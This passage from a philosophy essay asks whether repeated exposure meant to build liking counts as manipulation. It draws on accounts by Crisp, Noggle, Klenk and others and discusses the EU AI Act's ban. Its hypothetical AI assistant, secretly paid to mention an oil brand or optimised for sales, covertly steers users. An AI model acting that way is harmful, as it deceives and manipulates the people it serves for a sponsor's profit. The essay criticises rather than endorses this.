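Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, thinks Crisp's argument condemns too much. In his example, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist for help. If the hypnotist succeeds by working on an unconscious fear, he bypasses her reasoning, but she asked him to and doesn't mind how he does it. Aylsworth borrows John Christman's historical test and asks whether the person would accept the process that produced her desire. Aylsworth himself would happily let an exercise app manipulate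 him with reminders of his workout streak. Most advertising still fails the test, because few people would accept someone else's profit as a good reason for changing what they want.

The dispute's most useful result for scheduled exposure is that the same thirty repetitions can be acceptable when a person has asked for help learning to like lentils, but objectionable when a lentil company has paid for them.

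### When familiarity is a reason

A defender of scheduled exposure can argue that it doesn't bypass reason. Something a person has met many times without harm is probably safe, at least in the short run, so warming to it is a sensible response to evidence. Tasting provides even better evidence, since nobody can learn what spinach tastes like from a description. The philosopher Neil Levy defends "nudges to reason", prompts meant to make people more responsive to evidence, and argues that they threaten autonomy, at most, only when used in certain ways. Repeated tasting is perhaps one of these nudges.

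One reply is that familiarity is evidence of quality only if something other than the scheduler determines how often a person meets a thing. Suppose that half of all cooking oils are good, and that a good oil is in 60% of kitchens and a bad one in 20%. Someone who sees an oil in a friend's kitchen should raise her estimate of the probability that it is good from 50% to 75%. Seeing it in a second friend's kitchen should raise it to 90%, if the friends chose independently. But if an assistant mentions whichever brand has paid for mentions, and good and bad brands are equally likely to pay, her estimate should still be 50% after thirty mentions.

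The economist Phillip Nelson, whose argument both Arrington and Crisp discuss, would deny that good and bad brands are equally likely to pay for advertising. He held that heavy advertising is a sign of quality because advertising a bad product heavily wouldn't be profitable. Suppose he is partly right, and 60% of good brands buy a campaign but only 40% of bad ones do. Learning that an oil has a campaign should then raise the estimated chance that it is good from 50% to 60%. Further mentions shouldn't raise it more, because all thirty come from one decision to advertise. A user who treated just the first five as separate signs of quality would reach 88%. Counting repeated mentions as separate evidence normally serves people well, but a scheduler can exploit the habit.

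Nelson's premise is also doubtful in practice, since most brands in the large study of television advertising lost money on the last dollar they spent. Crisp objects that customers persuaded by advertising don't buy a product for its merits, so they won't be disappointed by a bad one and the market won't remove it. This goes too far, because a shopper whose shampoo leaves her hair greasy will notice even if she likes the brand.

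The reply is much weaker against repeated tasting. Parents decide how often a child is served spinach, but not how it tastes to her or whether it makes her ill. She learns something about spinach from each serving, and would learn the same if the servings had come by chance. A shopper who sees posters for a shampoo all year learns nothing from them about what it does. Tasting is still limited evidence, because harm can take years to appear, as it can with smoking.

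Another defence is that exposure is unavoidable. A shop has to put something at eye level, and an assistant that writes recipes will often mention an ingredient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of a man on a crowded train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the inevitability of some pattern of exposure doesn't justify choosing the most profitable one. In the recipe case, the company could easily have the assistant write "olive oil" and leave out the brand.

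### Parents, coffee drinkers, advertisers and assistants

The table compares four schedulers. The coffee drinker is the office worker from the previous section, and we assume here that she has decided to drink her coffee black until she likes it. The assistant is hypothetical, and its maker has sold mentions to an oil company without telling users.

| | Parent serving spinach | Coffee drinker | Shampoo advertiser | Assistant paid to mention an oil |
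| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The child sees the food but may not know the plan | Complete | The poster is visible and its purpose is obvious | Each mention is visible but the plan is not |
| Consent | None from the child | Yes | None | None to the plan |
| Aim | A child who eats vegetables | A taste she wants to have | Sales | Sales |
| Ease of exit | She can refuse a bite but not choose the menu | She can stop at any time | The poster is hard to avoid, but changing brands is easy | Changing oils is easy, but she doesn't know there is anything to leave |
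| Whose interests | Mainly the child's | Her own | Mainly the company's | Mainly the two companies' |

The coffee drinker isn't being manipulated on any account of manipulation. She reflected before she started, and she can't easily hide her plan from herself. Even if her husband reduces the milk without telling her when, he is carrying out her plan.

The accounts disagree more about parents. If secrecy is what matters, a mother who never mentions her plan is harder to defend than one who says "we're going to keep trying this", even if they serve the same spinach on the same days. For Noggle the plan is fine either way, because she isn't trying to make the child's desires worse. It is also fine on Barnhill's version, partly because liking spinach is in the child's interest. A four-year-old can't meaningfully consent, so consent can't settle the matter. A parent who used the same methods to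 make a child fond of cigarettes would have no such defence, so the defence depends heavily on the parent's aim and the child's interests.

The main difference between the advertiser and the assistant is disclosure. Both are there to sell products, but people expect a poster to be an advertisement. They ask an assistant for help, so they may take a brand named in a recipe as advice given in their interest. This case fits Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship. A salesperson who posed as a friend while secretly taking commission would also break those terms.

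None of the three accounts gives much weight to ease of exit. It matters more for Arrington's test, under which a choice is free if the person would act differently if she knew of a good reason to. A shopper who switches shampoos as soon as she hears that another is a dollar cheaper passes that test, however she came to like her usual brand's logo. Ease of exit also limits the damage when an influence is manipulative, so a habit-forming product is more worrying than an oil.

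The schedule may also be unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying. An assistant built this way might settle on mentioning an oil twelve times because twelve mentions sold the most, even if nobody at the company had thought about repetition. On Noggle's account, it is unclear who is manipulating the user. One response is that only people can manipulate and that the system does something similar. Michael Klenk's view is more useful here. He thinks manipulation is influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what one wants. A company that rewards its system for sales and never checks how the system achieves them fits that description.

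### Whether telling people would weaken the effect

If secrecy is the problem, the remedy is to tell people, but existing experiments have tested only some of the things a company could disclose. Among readers using a persuasive chatbot, "sponsored" labels and a warning only slightly reduced the share who chose a sponsored e-book. Warning people about biased autocomplete suggestions didn't reduce how much the suggestions shifted their views. In one study, telling people that they had already seen every image in a test did weaken the exposure effect. None of these experiments told people that someone had planned to show them something thirty times to make them like it.

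My guess is that such a message would reduce the effect for some people without removing it. It could make them discount their liking, as people seem to do when they attribute it to familiarity, or make them suspicious of the sponsor, as repeated advertisements for unknown brands can. It is less likely to undo a taste. Crisp himself expected the cinema audience in his ice-cream example to keep their craving after learning of the trick, though they would resent the management. (That story, a favourite in this literature, is probably false. Aylsworth notes that nobody has replicated the supposed experiment and that its author faced charges of having invented the data.)

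So disclosure might make an influence open without making it much weaker. On the hidden-influence account, the influence would then no longer be manipulation. For Sunstein, it would depend on whether the notice led people to think about their choice, which small print that nobody reads would not do. Disclosure would help more if people could also opt out, for example through a setting that removes brand names from recipes. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same thirty mentions, telling only one group about the schedule at the start, and comparing how much each group likes the oil and how many people in each turn the mentions off.

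### The European ban on manipulative AI

European law already prohibits some manipulation by AI, but the ban is narrower than any of these accounts. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Such a technique is prohibited only if it has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

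Visible repetition is not subliminal, so the Act would cover it only if it were purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Act's preamble says that a technique may qualify even when people are aware of it, if they can't control or resist it. But it also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. An openly sponsored oil would probably count as lawful persuasion, while a concealed schedule designed to work because users don't notice it could more plausibly count as manipulation.

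Even then, the company would usually escape the ban because the harm would be too small. Paying a dollar too much for olive oil isn't significant harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends partly on how severe and lasting it is, so a schedule that drew people into gambling or expensive debt would be more serious. An assistant that flashed a brand name too briefly to see would be using the kind of technique the Article names first, but it might still escape the ban because masked exposure has so little reliable effect on what people like, let alone on what they decide.

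A regulator would often find it hardest to prove that the schedule changed anyone's decision. An assistant may mention a betting site often to some users because they keep asking about betting. The regulator would need to compare them with similar users who received fewer mentions, and probably only the company would have the records to do that.
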